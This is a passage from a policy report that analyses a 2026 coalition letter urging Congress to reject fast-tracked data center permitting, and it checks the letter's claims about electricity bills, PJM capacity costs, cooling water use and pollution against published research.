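Maine came much closer to a moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed L.D. 307, which would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). It would have been the first statewide moratorium in the country. The bill would also have set up a council to study the effects of data centers.

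Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on 24 April. In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it shut in 2023. Local officials supported the project, which Mills expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She planned to set up the study council by executive order, and she signed a separate bill that excluded data centers from state business tax incentives.

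The Maine House voted on the veto on 29 April, the day the letter went to Congress. Supporters of the moratorium won 72–65 but needed 92 votes, two-thirds of those cast, to override the governor. The bill had originally passed the House 79–62, also short of two-thirds, The Maine Monitor reported.

Before the veto, Maine unions supported the bill while it only called for a study of possible restrictions, then turned against it when lawmakers added the temporary ban, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

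### What the April letter asks Congress to do

The signatories addressed the April letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, both Republicans, and to the Democratic minority leaders, Chuck Schumer in the Senate and Hakeem Jeffries in the House. They also copied the members of 13 committees.

The signatories mainly urge Congress to reject any legislation that would "fast-track permitting and development" for data centers, whether hyperscale, AI or conventional. They also want such provisions kept out of must-pass bills for the rest of the 119th Congress, which ends in early January 2027. They list six kinds of bill and add "any other legislative vehicles". The committees copied on the letter closely match this list, as the table shows. The letter lists the committees separately, so the table pairs them with bills based on what each committee handles.

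| Bill | What it does | Copied committees that handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting reform | Changes how federal agencies review projects | Senate Energy and Natural Resources; Senate Environment and Public Works; House Natural Resources; House Energy and Commerce |
| National Defense Authorization Act | Sets defense policy each year | Senate and House Armed Services |
| Appropriations | Funds the government | Senate and House Appropriations |
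| Water Resources Development Act | Authorizes Army Corps of Engineers water projects | Senate Environment and Public Works; House Transportation and Infrastructure |
| Farm Bill | Sets farm, food aid and rural programs | Senate and House Agriculture |
| "Reconciliation 2.0" | Would change taxes and spending | Senate and House Budget |

"Reconciliation 2.0" was the nickname for a possible second budget reconciliation bill after the one Republicans passed in 2025. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, so Democrats could not have filibustered it. But Senate rules largely confine these bills to taxes, spending and debt, so a change in permitting law is hard to include.

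Permitting reform is an odd item on a list of must-pass bills, because Congress had failed to pass it for years, but the Senate talks made it the most likely place for a data center provision in April 2026. The signatories do not ask Congress to drop permitting reform altogether. On a narrow reading, they object only to special help for data centers and would accept a bill that never mentioned them. But they also object to "common sense" reforms that would weaken NEPA, the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act, and that objection applies to a general bill such as the SPEED Act. The broader reading, that they oppose such general bills too, fits the rest of the letter better.

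In their second request, the signatories ask for "bipartisan action" to stop Trump from using his executive powers, including his national security powers, to speed up data centers. They cite the energy emergency and the federal moves on grid connections as examples, but omit Executive Order 14318, which deals directly with data center permits. They also do not name a statute for Congress to amend. Trump could veto a law limiting his powers, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

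This request was therefore much harder to win than the main one. The signatories would get most of what they wanted if Congress left the permitting laws alone, and 41 senators could usually block a change.

### The proposals

The letter mostly lists harms under eight headings: electricity bills, water, air pollution and climate, environmental justice, mining and tribal lands, democracy, jobs, and wildlife habitat. The signatories introduce the list as examples of harm with recommendations for Congress, but they make concrete proposals under only two headings. Later sections of this report check the letter's main figures.

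On electricity bills, the signatories suggest making data centers a separate rate class. A rate class is a group of customers who pay under the same price schedule, such as households or factories. A separate class would make it easier for regulators to charge data centers for the power plants and lines built to serve them. State regulators approve retail rates, so Congress would have to persuade or require the states to create the class. The signatories also want technology companies to report their energy use to FERC and the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, and to pay a "fair share" of costs, though they give no formula for calculating it.

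Under habitat, the groups ask Congress to require comprehensive environmental reviews and offer incentives for building on previously developed land. Requiring reviews for every data center would be a large change, because NEPA does not apply to many of them. The incentives are more modest and have some appeal for developers, since an old industrial site may already have power lines and water pipes. The mill in Jay is such a site, and the Maine moratorium would have blocked the project there.

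Under the remaining six headings, the signatories give warnings but propose no specific remedy. On water, for example, they say that evaporative cooling strains supplies in dry regions and that closed-loop cooling uses toxic chemicals and more energy. They do not say which system Congress should prefer, or whether it should limit water use. Under the heading on democracy, they criticize nondisclosure agreements and corporate lobbying, and cite the attempt by Blackstone Infrastructure Partners, an investment fund, to buy New Mexico's largest electric utility. They warn against any legislation that leaves corporate secrecy and concentrated market power untouched, but propose no rule on either.

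### What the letter leaves out

The April letter contains no call for a moratorium, though the signatories cite "growing support for halting new construction" as evidence of public concern. They also do not endorse the Sanders bill, which Food & Water Watch, one of their lead groups, had endorsed a month earlier.

The groups also did not name any bill that would speed up data centers, not even the SPEED Act. They did not send a copy to the House Judiciary Committee, which could still have returned to the Protect American AI Act. Because the request named no bill, it could cover bills not yet written, but it was hard for members of Congress to tell which parts of an existing bill the groups would accept.

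The letter does not blame either party in Congress. The phrase "Republican-led efforts" comes from Common Dreams' *Citing 'Irreversible Harm,' 100+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center* (2026), a report by a progressive news site. It fits the Protect American AI Act and the president's orders, but it fits the SPEED Act and the Senate permitting talks less well, since Democrats were involved in both.

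### Who signed

The signatories write on behalf of "our 120 organizations", while WE ACT for Environmental Justice's press release, *Congress Urged to Reject Fast-Tracking of Harmful Data Centers* (2026), gives the number as "nearly 120". The list of signatories has 121 lines, but Climate Justice Alliance and the Alliance for Democracy each appear twice, and one line, "Retired Nurse-Midwife", seems to describe an individual. That leaves 118 organizations, so the press release is correct.

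Eight groups are listed first, out of alphabetical order. Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green are from Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI built a large data center called Colossus. Young, Gifted & Green also works nationally. WE ACT for Environmental Justice is based in northern Manhattan. The other five are the Center for Biological Diversity, Climate Justice Alliance, Earthworks, Food & Water Watch and Friends of the Earth.

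The rest range from national organizations, including Greenpeace USA, 350.org, Clean Water Action and the League of Conservation Voters, to neighborhood and county groups such as Protect Decatur Township and the Greater Troy Neighborhood Association in Indianapolis. Of the national groups, the League can probably help the organizers most with Congress, because it scores members on their environmental votes and spends money in elections. Paradox Farm also signed, and the total counts each signer once regardless of size.

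River and drinking-water groups, including Waterkeeper Alliance and the Alabama Rivers Alliance, make up one large block. About ten signatories campaign on nuclear power or nuclear waste, such as the Snake River Alliance in Idaho and the Vermont Yankee Decommissioning Alliance. Their interest probably comes from the technology industry's plans to buy nuclear electricity. The signatories also include nurses' and doctors' groups, two religious groups, several farm organizations, the peace group CODEPINK and the research institute Data & Society.

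The press release describes the signatories as "community, labor, climate and environmental justice organizations", but few are labor groups. The only labor union is AFGE Local 704, which represents Environmental Protection Agency staff in six Midwestern states. CHIPS Communities United, a coalition that includes unions, environmental groups and community groups, focuses on federal subsidies for computer chip factories. The Ohio Farmers Union and a county affiliate are farmers' associations, not labor unions.

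### Who did not sign

No national union and no building trades union signed the letter. Many construction unions want data centers because their members build them. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. It wanted strong labor standards instead. Unions have also opposed state proposals that fall well short of a ban. Fortune (2026) reported that they worked against Illinois standards that would have required data centers to supply their own energy, and against ending Virginia's sales tax exemption.

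Unions are divided over data centers, though. At a Sanders press conference in April, the co-president of National Nurses United called the growth of AI data centers a public health and workers' rights crisis, but her union did not sign the letter either. The signatories acknowledge that "an increasing number of local and national unions" support data centers, but say most of the jobs end when construction does.

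The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council, Earthjustice, Defenders of Wildlife and the consumer group Public Citizen are also missing from the April letter. All five had signed the March letter against the Protect American AI Act, Earthjustice through its political arm. That letter, AAFA's *Judicial Review and Civil Justice Provisions in the “Protect American AI Act”* (2026), had 138 signatories. The National Wildlife Federation and the NAACP are on neither list, although the April letter cites a National Wildlife Federation article and uses the NAACP's legal dispute with xAI as an example.

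Some groups that did not sign may have seen the letter too late or preferred to lobby alone, so a missing signature does not show disagreement. *A Better Way To Be Relevant* (Colman, 2026) reported that by July the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and Earthjustice were all expanding national campaigns on data centers. But the two letters made different demands. The March letter defended the right to sue over unlawful permits, a cause that nearly every environmental group shares. The April letter also covered the wider permitting talks, where a large national group might have hoped to win faster approval of power lines for wind and solar.

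Comparing the lists also helps explain why the April letter does not call for a moratorium. Only 32 of its signatories, a little over a quarter, had signed the December letter, and only two of the eight lead groups had, Food & Water Watch and Friends of the Earth. Seven of the eight had signed in March, counting the political arm of Friends of the Earth. The League of Conservation Voters had signed in March but not in December. Some of these groups might not have signed a letter that demanded a moratorium, although the organizers have not given that as their reason for leaving it out.

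### The organizers' statements

In the press release, the two Memphis leaders described Colossus as a warning to other cities. LaTricea Adams, who heads Young, Gifted & Green, said that officials had backed the data center "while community voices were shut out". KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution accused the authorities of sacrificing majority-Black neighborhoods and asked Congress to stop it.

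The policy staff in Washington focused on secrecy and enforcement. Camden Weber of the Center for Biological Diversity accused technology companies of hiding how much energy and water their data centers use. Yosef Robele of WE ACT criticized nondisclosure agreements that keep residents uninformed, and asked Congress to protect and strengthen NEPA. Mar Zepeda Salazar of Climate Justice Alliance asked what would hold companies accountable if Congress loosened the rules.

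Two of the statements go further than the letter. Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch wanted Congress to "put the brakes on these projects" while researchers studied their effect on water supplies. Raena Garcia of Friends of the Earth said Congress should "halt altogether" the industry's attempts to expand data centers "without meaningful protections". Both groups had signed the December letter, and in June both joined a new call for a moratorium.

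On the day the letter went out, the House energy subcommittee held a hearing on bills to protect ratepayers from the cost of data centers. Portuondo (2026) reported in *Lawmakers agree the data center boom shouldn’t hurt ratepayers* that members of both parties supported that goal but were far from agreeing on a law. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, had written to the subcommittee the day before, and argued in *Permitting Reform, Not Data Center Bans, Will Lower Energy Costs for Americans* (2026) that faster permitting was the better way to lower power bills.

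## Do data centers raise electricity bills?

The first harm that the April letter's signatories list is to electricity customers. They write that data centers need expensive new power plants and lines, and that utilities are "shifting these costs directly onto ratepayers". The signatories' figures for electricity demand are sound, but they credit their main price forecast to the wrong forecaster. The evidence suggests that the effect on bills varies by time and place. Data centers probably left average US rates unchanged or slightly lower up to 2024. Since 2025 they have raised costs in the region that PJM Interconnection serves, which covers 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC.

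### How much electricity data centers use

The signatories say data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and will use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. These figures come from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced for the Department of Energy. Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028* gives the totals as 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and 325 to 580 in 2028.

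The laboratory bases its estimate on equipment data rather than utility meter readings. Researchers start with shipments of servers and AI chips and work out how many are still running. They multiply that number by the average power each type draws, allowing for the time it sits idle. Then they add storage, network equipment, and the electricity for cooling and other building systems, which they simulate for different facility types and locations. They leave out cryptocurrency mining.

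*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate in June 2026. It put data center consumption in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours, or 4.7 percent of the US total, and slightly lowered the figures for earlier years. Its central forecast for 2028 is 464 terawatt-hours, near the middle of the range the signatories cite. For 2030, the central forecast is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

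The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how heavily AI servers will be used. If servers that answer users' requests run at 30 percent of their capacity instead of 20 percent, and draw more power when idle, the 2030 figure rises to 782 terawatt-hours. The forecast also assumes that current trends continue, so a shortage of grid power could make it too high. In the central case, data centers account for a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. The rest would come from other uses, including factories, electric vehicles and electric heating.

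### The 40 percent forecast

The signatories also write that the Energy Information Administration (EIA) "projects electricity prices could rise up to 40% by 2030 compared to 2025". The forecast appears to come from the consulting firm ICF, not the EIA.

The passage in the letter links to an article by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI). The article credits the EIA with a different number, an 11.5 percent rise in residential prices during 2025. Its next sentence gives the increase of "up to 40% by 2030" without naming a forecaster, so a reader could easily assume that both numbers came from the EIA.

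ICF had published the same number for the same five years in May 2025. *Rising current* (Batra, Harris and colleagues, 2025) forecast that residential rates would rise 15 to 40 percent, and Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) credited the forecast to ICF that September. The forecast covers only National Grid in New York, PG&E in California, DTE in Michigan and BGE in Maryland, so 40 percent is the top of the range for those four utilities, not a national figure.

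ICF did not adjust its forecast for inflation. If prices in general rose 2.5 percent a year, a 40 percent increase would be about 24 percent in real terms, and a 15 percent increase would be less than 2 percent. The forecast also reflects every source of new demand, so it cannot show how much data centers contribute. ICF expected US demand to grow 25 percent between 2023 and 2030, while the EIA forecast it cites for comparison projected 12 percent, even with high economic growth. The signatories attributed ICF's forecast to the EIA, although it assumed about twice as much demand growth as the EIA's own.

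A better number came from researchers at North Carolina State and Carnegie Mellon universities. They estimated that data centers would raise average US bills by 8 percent through 2030, and by up to 25 percent in northern Virginia, according to Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025).

### How a data center affects other people's bills

A regulated utility sets its rates to recover its costs, so the average rate is roughly its total cost divided by the electricity it sells. Many of those costs, such as those of power lines and substations, hardly change when customers use more electricity. If a data center can use existing equipment, it helps cover the cost of that equipment, and everyone's rate can fall. If the utility has to build new plants and lines, total costs rise, and the effect on other customers depends on how regulators divide those costs.

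Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours a year. It has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy, so its customers pay an average of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,400. Then a 500-megawatt data center opens and uses 4 terawatt-hours a year. Its energy costs $160 million a year, and the new plants and lines it needs cost another $300 million a year.

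| What happens | Data center pays, per kWh | Other customers pay, per kWh | Household's annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | – | 14.0 cents | $1,400 |
| All customers pay the same rate | 13.3 cents | 13.3 cents | $1,329 |
| The data center pays all the costs it adds | 11.5 cents | 14.0 cents | $1,400 |
| The data center pays for its energy and half the new equipment | 7.8 cents | 15.5 cents | $1,550 |
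| The developer cancels after the utility has built the equipment | Nothing | 17.0 cents | $1,700 |

The same data center can save the household $71 or cost it $150, depending on the rule. The household's bill falls if the data center pays more than 11.5 cents, the cost of serving it, because the excess helps cover the utility's old fixed costs. The bill rises if the data center pays less. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) derive a similar condition in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*. They find that new demand lowers average prices if the cost of supplying it, including enough plant capacity for peak hours, is below the current average cost.

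The table leaves out the data center's effect on energy prices. Many utilities buy energy in wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment generally sets the price paid to every plant. Suppose the data center's demand raises that price from 4 to 5 cents. Other customers now pay $100 million more for the energy they were already using. The household's bill rises to $1,500 even if the data center pays for its own energy and all of its new equipment. If everyone pays the same rate, the bill is $1,429, so the household pays $29 more than before the data center, instead of $71 less.

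The last row of the table shows what utilities call a stranded cost, the cost of equipment whose expected customer never arrives or leaves early. The risk is large because developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site. According to EESI, utilities received requests to connect at least 700 gigawatts of data centers in 2025, compared with average US electricity consumption of 477 gigawatts in 2023. These projects cannot all be real. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, who heads the power company Vistra, blamed "speculation from developers" for overstated demand, especially in Texas.

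### Rates from 2015 to 2024

US residential electricity prices have risen about 33 percent since 2019, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Data centers grew quickly over the same years, but the largest price increases were often outside the states where they grew most. California added few data centers for its size, yet its average prices rose nearly 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs. In Virginia, where data centers use over 20 percent of the electricity, rates rose by about the national average.

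Watten and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same pattern for electricity demand in general, with prices tending to rise less in states where use grew. This does not prove that growth lowers prices, because developers looking for cheap power will choose states where prices are low and likely to stay low.

To get around this problem, Watten and colleagues looked for something that attracts data centers but doesn't directly affect electricity prices. They chose the miles of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow the interstates. They used this mileage, which economists would call an instrumental variable, to predict where data centers would go. They then compared electricity rates across the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024, allowing for each state's population and economic output.

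They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by 3.5 percent, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They also found no sign that households were generally subsidizing businesses. Household rates tended to fall when commercial and industrial customers used more power.

Their best-known result is that data centers lowered the average household's rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024. That figure is probably too high, because they applied their estimate for the whole decade to those five years. Their separate estimate for 2019–2024 is half as large and implies a drop of just under 3 percent. Simpler comparisons of the same state over time show almost no effect.

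The method has weaknesses too. The 1947 highway map is the same every year, so the method cannot separate the effect of data centers from the effects of other lasting differences between states with many highways and states with few. The map is also a fairly weak predictor of data center growth over the full decade, though the authors used a statistical test designed for that problem. Most of them work at EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electric utilities, which profit from growth. Still, if data centers had sharply raised rates across the country before 2025, the study should have found some sign of it.

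Watten and colleagues warn that the pattern may not last, because much larger AI data centers could push the grid into shortages that the earlier, smaller ones did not cause. Gas turbines and transformers are now scarce and expensive.

### Capacity costs in PJM

A shortage of this kind has already developed in PJM. The grid operator buys energy as power plants produce it and also holds auctions for capacity, a promise that a plant will be available when demand peaks. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, in an amount based on its demand forecast. Every selected plant, old or new, generally receives the auction price, so a few extra gigawatts of forecast demand can raise payments to all of them.

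PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centers in the forecast. In the July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion in charges, or 38 percent, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion. Carrier Management (2026) reported the July figure as an increase of more than 60 percent. Both percentages are correct, because $6.3 billion is 38 percent of the total and 62 percent of the $10.1 billion the auction would have cost without data centers.

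Much of this money pays for data centers that do not exist yet. In the previous auction, held in December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones still to be built, Utility Dive reported. Without a price cap, that auction would have cost $9.9 billion more.

The effect on an individual bill is much smaller than these amounts. According to PJM (2026), the $16.4 billion is not what customers actually pay, because some utilities own their plants or have contracts at other prices. Capacity made up only 17.1 percent of PJM's wholesale power costs in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reported that the data center share of capacity costs was $10.48 per megawatt-hour from January through July, or 9 percent of the wholesale price. If utilities passed all of it on, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours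 a year would pay about $105 a year for it.

Wholesale power in PJM cost $36.96 more per megawatt-hour than a year earlier. Even if the whole data center charge were new, it would account for less than 30 percent of that increase. But the monitor's figure for that charge covers only capacity costs. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs.

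Some analysts blame PJM more than the data centers. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centers and the grid. Their explanation and the monitor's can both be true, because a model that makes PJM buy too much capacity, or undervalue the plants it has, also raises what each new data center costs everyone else.

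Bowring also wants PJM to change its rules so that data centers arrange their own new generation or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then not pay for capacity that a canceled data center never uses. In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

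The PJM evidence is compatible with the EPRI study. EPRI's data end in 2024, and the first of the four expensive auctions covered the year that began in June 2025. EPRI also compared states with each other, so it could have missed costs that a regional market spreads across 13 states. It tested for effects on neighboring states and found a small price increase that was not statistically significant, but the highway map was almost useless for that test.

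### A forecast for Texas

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if all 371 existing and announced data center projects in Texas, which together would need 38.9 gigawatts, were running by 2030. The researchers simulated the grid from May through October, chose the cheapest mix of new plants and lines, and calculated the effect on residential customers.

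In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68 percent of the increase, and charges for new transmission cause the rest. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The researchers then changed the rule for sharing transmission costs. In the main case, data centers pay about $0.82 billion of the $2.7 billion annual cost of new lines. If they paid none of it, households would pay 1.87 cents more per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.64. A fairer division of costs helps, but most of the increase would remain because it comes from the market price.

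What gets built matters more. If companies could build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents, though people near the data centers would also live near the plants. If gas plants could be built only at existing sites, building new transmission as well as plants and batteries would cut the required investment from $16.7 billion to $4.5 billion a year. Supporters of faster permitting can fairly cite that result, since delaying a power line can also raise bills.

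The forecast assumes demand from projects that may never open. With half that demand, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 to 0.71 cents. With a quarter, it falls to 0.67 cents, so even much smaller growth could noticeably raise Texas bills.

### Separate rates for data centers

The signatories' main remedy is a separate rate class for data centers. Regulators divide a utility's costs among classes of customers, partly according to how much electricity each class uses at peak times. If data centers share a class with factories and office buildings, the costs of serving them are combined with the costs of serving those other customers.

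A separate class does not by itself protect other customers if a project fails, so states often add contract terms. Loyola University Chicago's *AI Data Centers and Rising Electric Bills* lists the main ones:

- a minimum bill, which a data center owes even if it uses little power;
- an upfront contribution toward new equipment;
- an exit fee if the developer cancels or leaves early.

In the example above, an exit fee or minimum bill that covered the full $300 million a year would keep the household's bill at $1,400 after a cancellation.

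Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued minimum bills or long contracts for large new customers, according to Watten and colleagues. Kiowa County Press' *AI data centers are using more power* reported that Dominion Energy proposed a separate customer class for data centers in Virginia. State regulators approved one in November 2025 for customers of 25 megawatts or more, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a similar 85 percent minimum for new data centers served by AEP Ohio. A 2025 Texas law requires a review of how the state divides transmission costs.

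Such rules can stop a utility from charging households for a data center's substation, because a state regulator controls that cost. But a data center in Virginia can still raise the capacity price in New Jersey. In August, PJM proposed a special auction to cover its capacity shortfall, and said the plan would work only if states protected retail customers from cost shifts, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

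Federal efforts to limit price increases have so far relied partly on companies' promises. On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring considers the pledge impossible to keep under PJM's current rules because the auction charges everyone the same price. The House later passed a ratepayer bill that, according to EESI, would make state regulators consider charging large customers the full cost of the plants and grid upgrades they need. BAAJA also includes a federal cost rule.

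## Water use, air pollution and climate emissions

The signatories of the April letter also give figures for water use, deaths from air pollution and carbon emissions. Most of these figures come from published research, but the signatories misdescribe several, including the national total for water and the share of fossil power. In all three areas, most of the estimated impact comes from the power plants that supply data centers, often from far away. When a data center has its own gas plant, however, its neighbors breathe the exhaust, and developers are planning many such plants.

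### How cooling uses water

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which a data center has to remove continuously. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes up to three connected cooling loops. The first carries heat away from the servers in air or liquid. The second, usually chilled water, carries that heat to a chiller, which is a refrigeration machine. The third releases the heat outdoors, and its design largely determines how much water the site uses.

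In an evaporative system, warm water sprays down through a cooling tower while air moves up. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. The operator replaces the lost water and, because evaporation leaves minerals behind, regularly drains some of the rest. In a dry system, fans blow outside air over sealed coils, as in a car radiator, and no water evaporates.

The term "closed-loop" can be misleading because it may describe only the liquid that cools the servers. A data center can recirculate that liquid and still evaporate water in a tower outside. If every loop is sealed and the outdoor cooler is dry, the site needs little water beyond the first fill. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data center takes 120,000 to 400,000 gallons, about what three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

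The signatories object that closed-loop systems need toxic chemicals, which could pollute waterways if operators dispose of them badly. This can happen, but only occasionally, because operators rarely flush the loops. The signatories also object that closed-loop systems use more energy, which is usually true of dry cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a technology company's new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand during summer peaks by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling.

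Dry cooling saves water at the data center but needs more electricity, and many power plants also evaporate water, which offsets part of the saving. Suppose an evaporative site uses 2.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, the highest national average Masanet found in forecasts for 2030. Dry cooling would save all of that but might need an extra 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that the power plants supplying data centers consume an average of 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the extra electricity would consume 0.9 liters, and total water use would fall by 1.6 liters. At a site that evaporated only 0.5 liters, the switch would increase total water use, though it would still help the local water supply.

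Newer AI hardware may weaken this trade-off. Some liquid-cooled servers can run with coolant at 45°C (113°F). A dry cooler can supply coolant at that temperature without a chiller when the outside air is no hotter than about 40°C (104°F), and most climates stay below that most of the time. A new AI campus could therefore use little water without using much more electricity, although it would still need chillers for the hottest days.

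### The 17 billion gallons

The signatories write that hyperscale data centers consume 17 billion gallons of water a year. They link to Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*, which gives that number for all US data centers in 2023. Pew took it from Shehabi and colleagues, who estimated 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons). EPRI (2025) also gives 17.4 billion gallons for all data centers.

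Hyperscale sites and colocation sites, which rent space to other companies, together used 84 percent of that water, or about 14.6 billion gallons, so hyperscale sites alone must have used less. But Shehabi and colleagues expected hyperscale sites to use 16 to 33 billion gallons in 2028, so their use could soon exceed a number that was too high for 2023. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, notes that hyperscale sites can be relatively efficient for the work they do, but are so large that they drive much of the growth in demand.

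Masanet gives 138 gallons a day as indoor use in an average US home. At that rate, 17.4 billion gallons would supply about 345,000 homes for a year, or roughly a quarter of one percent of US households.

The signatories leave out the water consumed in generating electricity for data centers. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that this came to nearly 800 billion liters (about 210 billion gallons) in 2023, 12 times as much as the data centers consumed on site.

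The power plant figure is less certain because it includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Researchers disagree about how much of that evaporation to count. They can subtract the water that would have evaporated without the dam and assign part of the rest to irrigation, flood control and recreation. Masanet shows that these choices alone can change the US figure for hydropower from about 4 liters per kilowatt-hour to 84.

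Different treatment of reservoirs may also help explain why a United Nations University study's global estimate is much higher. The study, reported by the Associated Press, estimated that powering the world's data centers used 1.2 trillion gallons of water in one year, or about 10 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is more than twice the US average from Shehabi and colleagues.

Forecasts of on-site water use vary almost as much. Using assumptions from published studies, Masanet calculated that US data centers could consume 66 billion to 1.5 trillion liters (about 17 to 400 billion gallons) on site in 2030. The low figure is based on slower growth and a major shift to advanced liquid cooling, and the high figure on fast growth and mostly air-cooled servers with evaporative cooling outdoors. Han and colleagues expect 60 to 110 billion gallons if data centers keep using as much water per unit of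 computing as in 2024, and about half that if efficiency improves quickly.

### Five million gallons a day

The signatories also write that large data centers consume "up to 5 million gallons a day". At that rate every day, a site would use 1.8 billion gallons a year, and about nine such sites would account for the whole national total. The country has far more than nine large sites. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 hyperscale data centers.

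Five million gallons a day is an upper extreme, at least as an average over a year, and a typical site uses much less. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt US data center consumes about 190,000 gallons a day on site, or 530,000 gallons including the water used to supply its power. At the same rate, a 500-megawatt campus would use just under a million gallons a day on site.

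Using 5 million gallons is less unusual on a single hot day than as a daily average. According to Han and colleagues, the peak demand of a large data center with evaporative cooling often exceeds 1 million gallons a day, and some planned sites may need 8 million. Use on the busiest day is often six times the daily average and sometimes more than ten times. If a site needed 5 million gallons on its hottest day, and that was six times its daily average, it would use about 300 million gallons a year. That is one-sixth of what the signatories' figure seems to imply, but the local utility would still need enough wells, pipes and treatment equipment to supply 5 million gallons in a day.

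Many utilities do not have that much to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, a request for 6 million gallons a day for a proposed data center could have taken all of the county's surplus, and a water authority representative responded that "we just don't have the water". In Indiana, a company may be unable to run its data center at full capacity until 2031, when a water project costing more than $1 billion is due to deliver 8 million gallons a day. In Wisconsin, a developer is paying over $100 million for upgrades after requesting 1.2 million gallons a day from a town with less than 2 million to spare.

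Han and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if their water intensity does not improve. New York City's system supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. With rapid improvement, the need would fall to between 227 and 604 million. The researchers are more concerned about hot days, when households also use the most water, than about the annual total, which would be only about 1 percent of the water that US public systems withdraw.

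In a dry river basin, the annual total matters too. Data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with 12 percent for other customers of public systems, so much less returns to rivers or treatment plants for reuse. Masanet notes that many US data centers with evaporative cooling are in water-stressed regions. Their share of national water use is therefore a poor measure of whether a particular town has enough water to supply one.

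### Diesel generators

Burning diesel, coal or gas releases nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles. Coal plants and diesel generators also emit fine particles directly. These particles can cause heart disease, asthma attacks and early death, and the EPA has found no level of exposure that is entirely safe.

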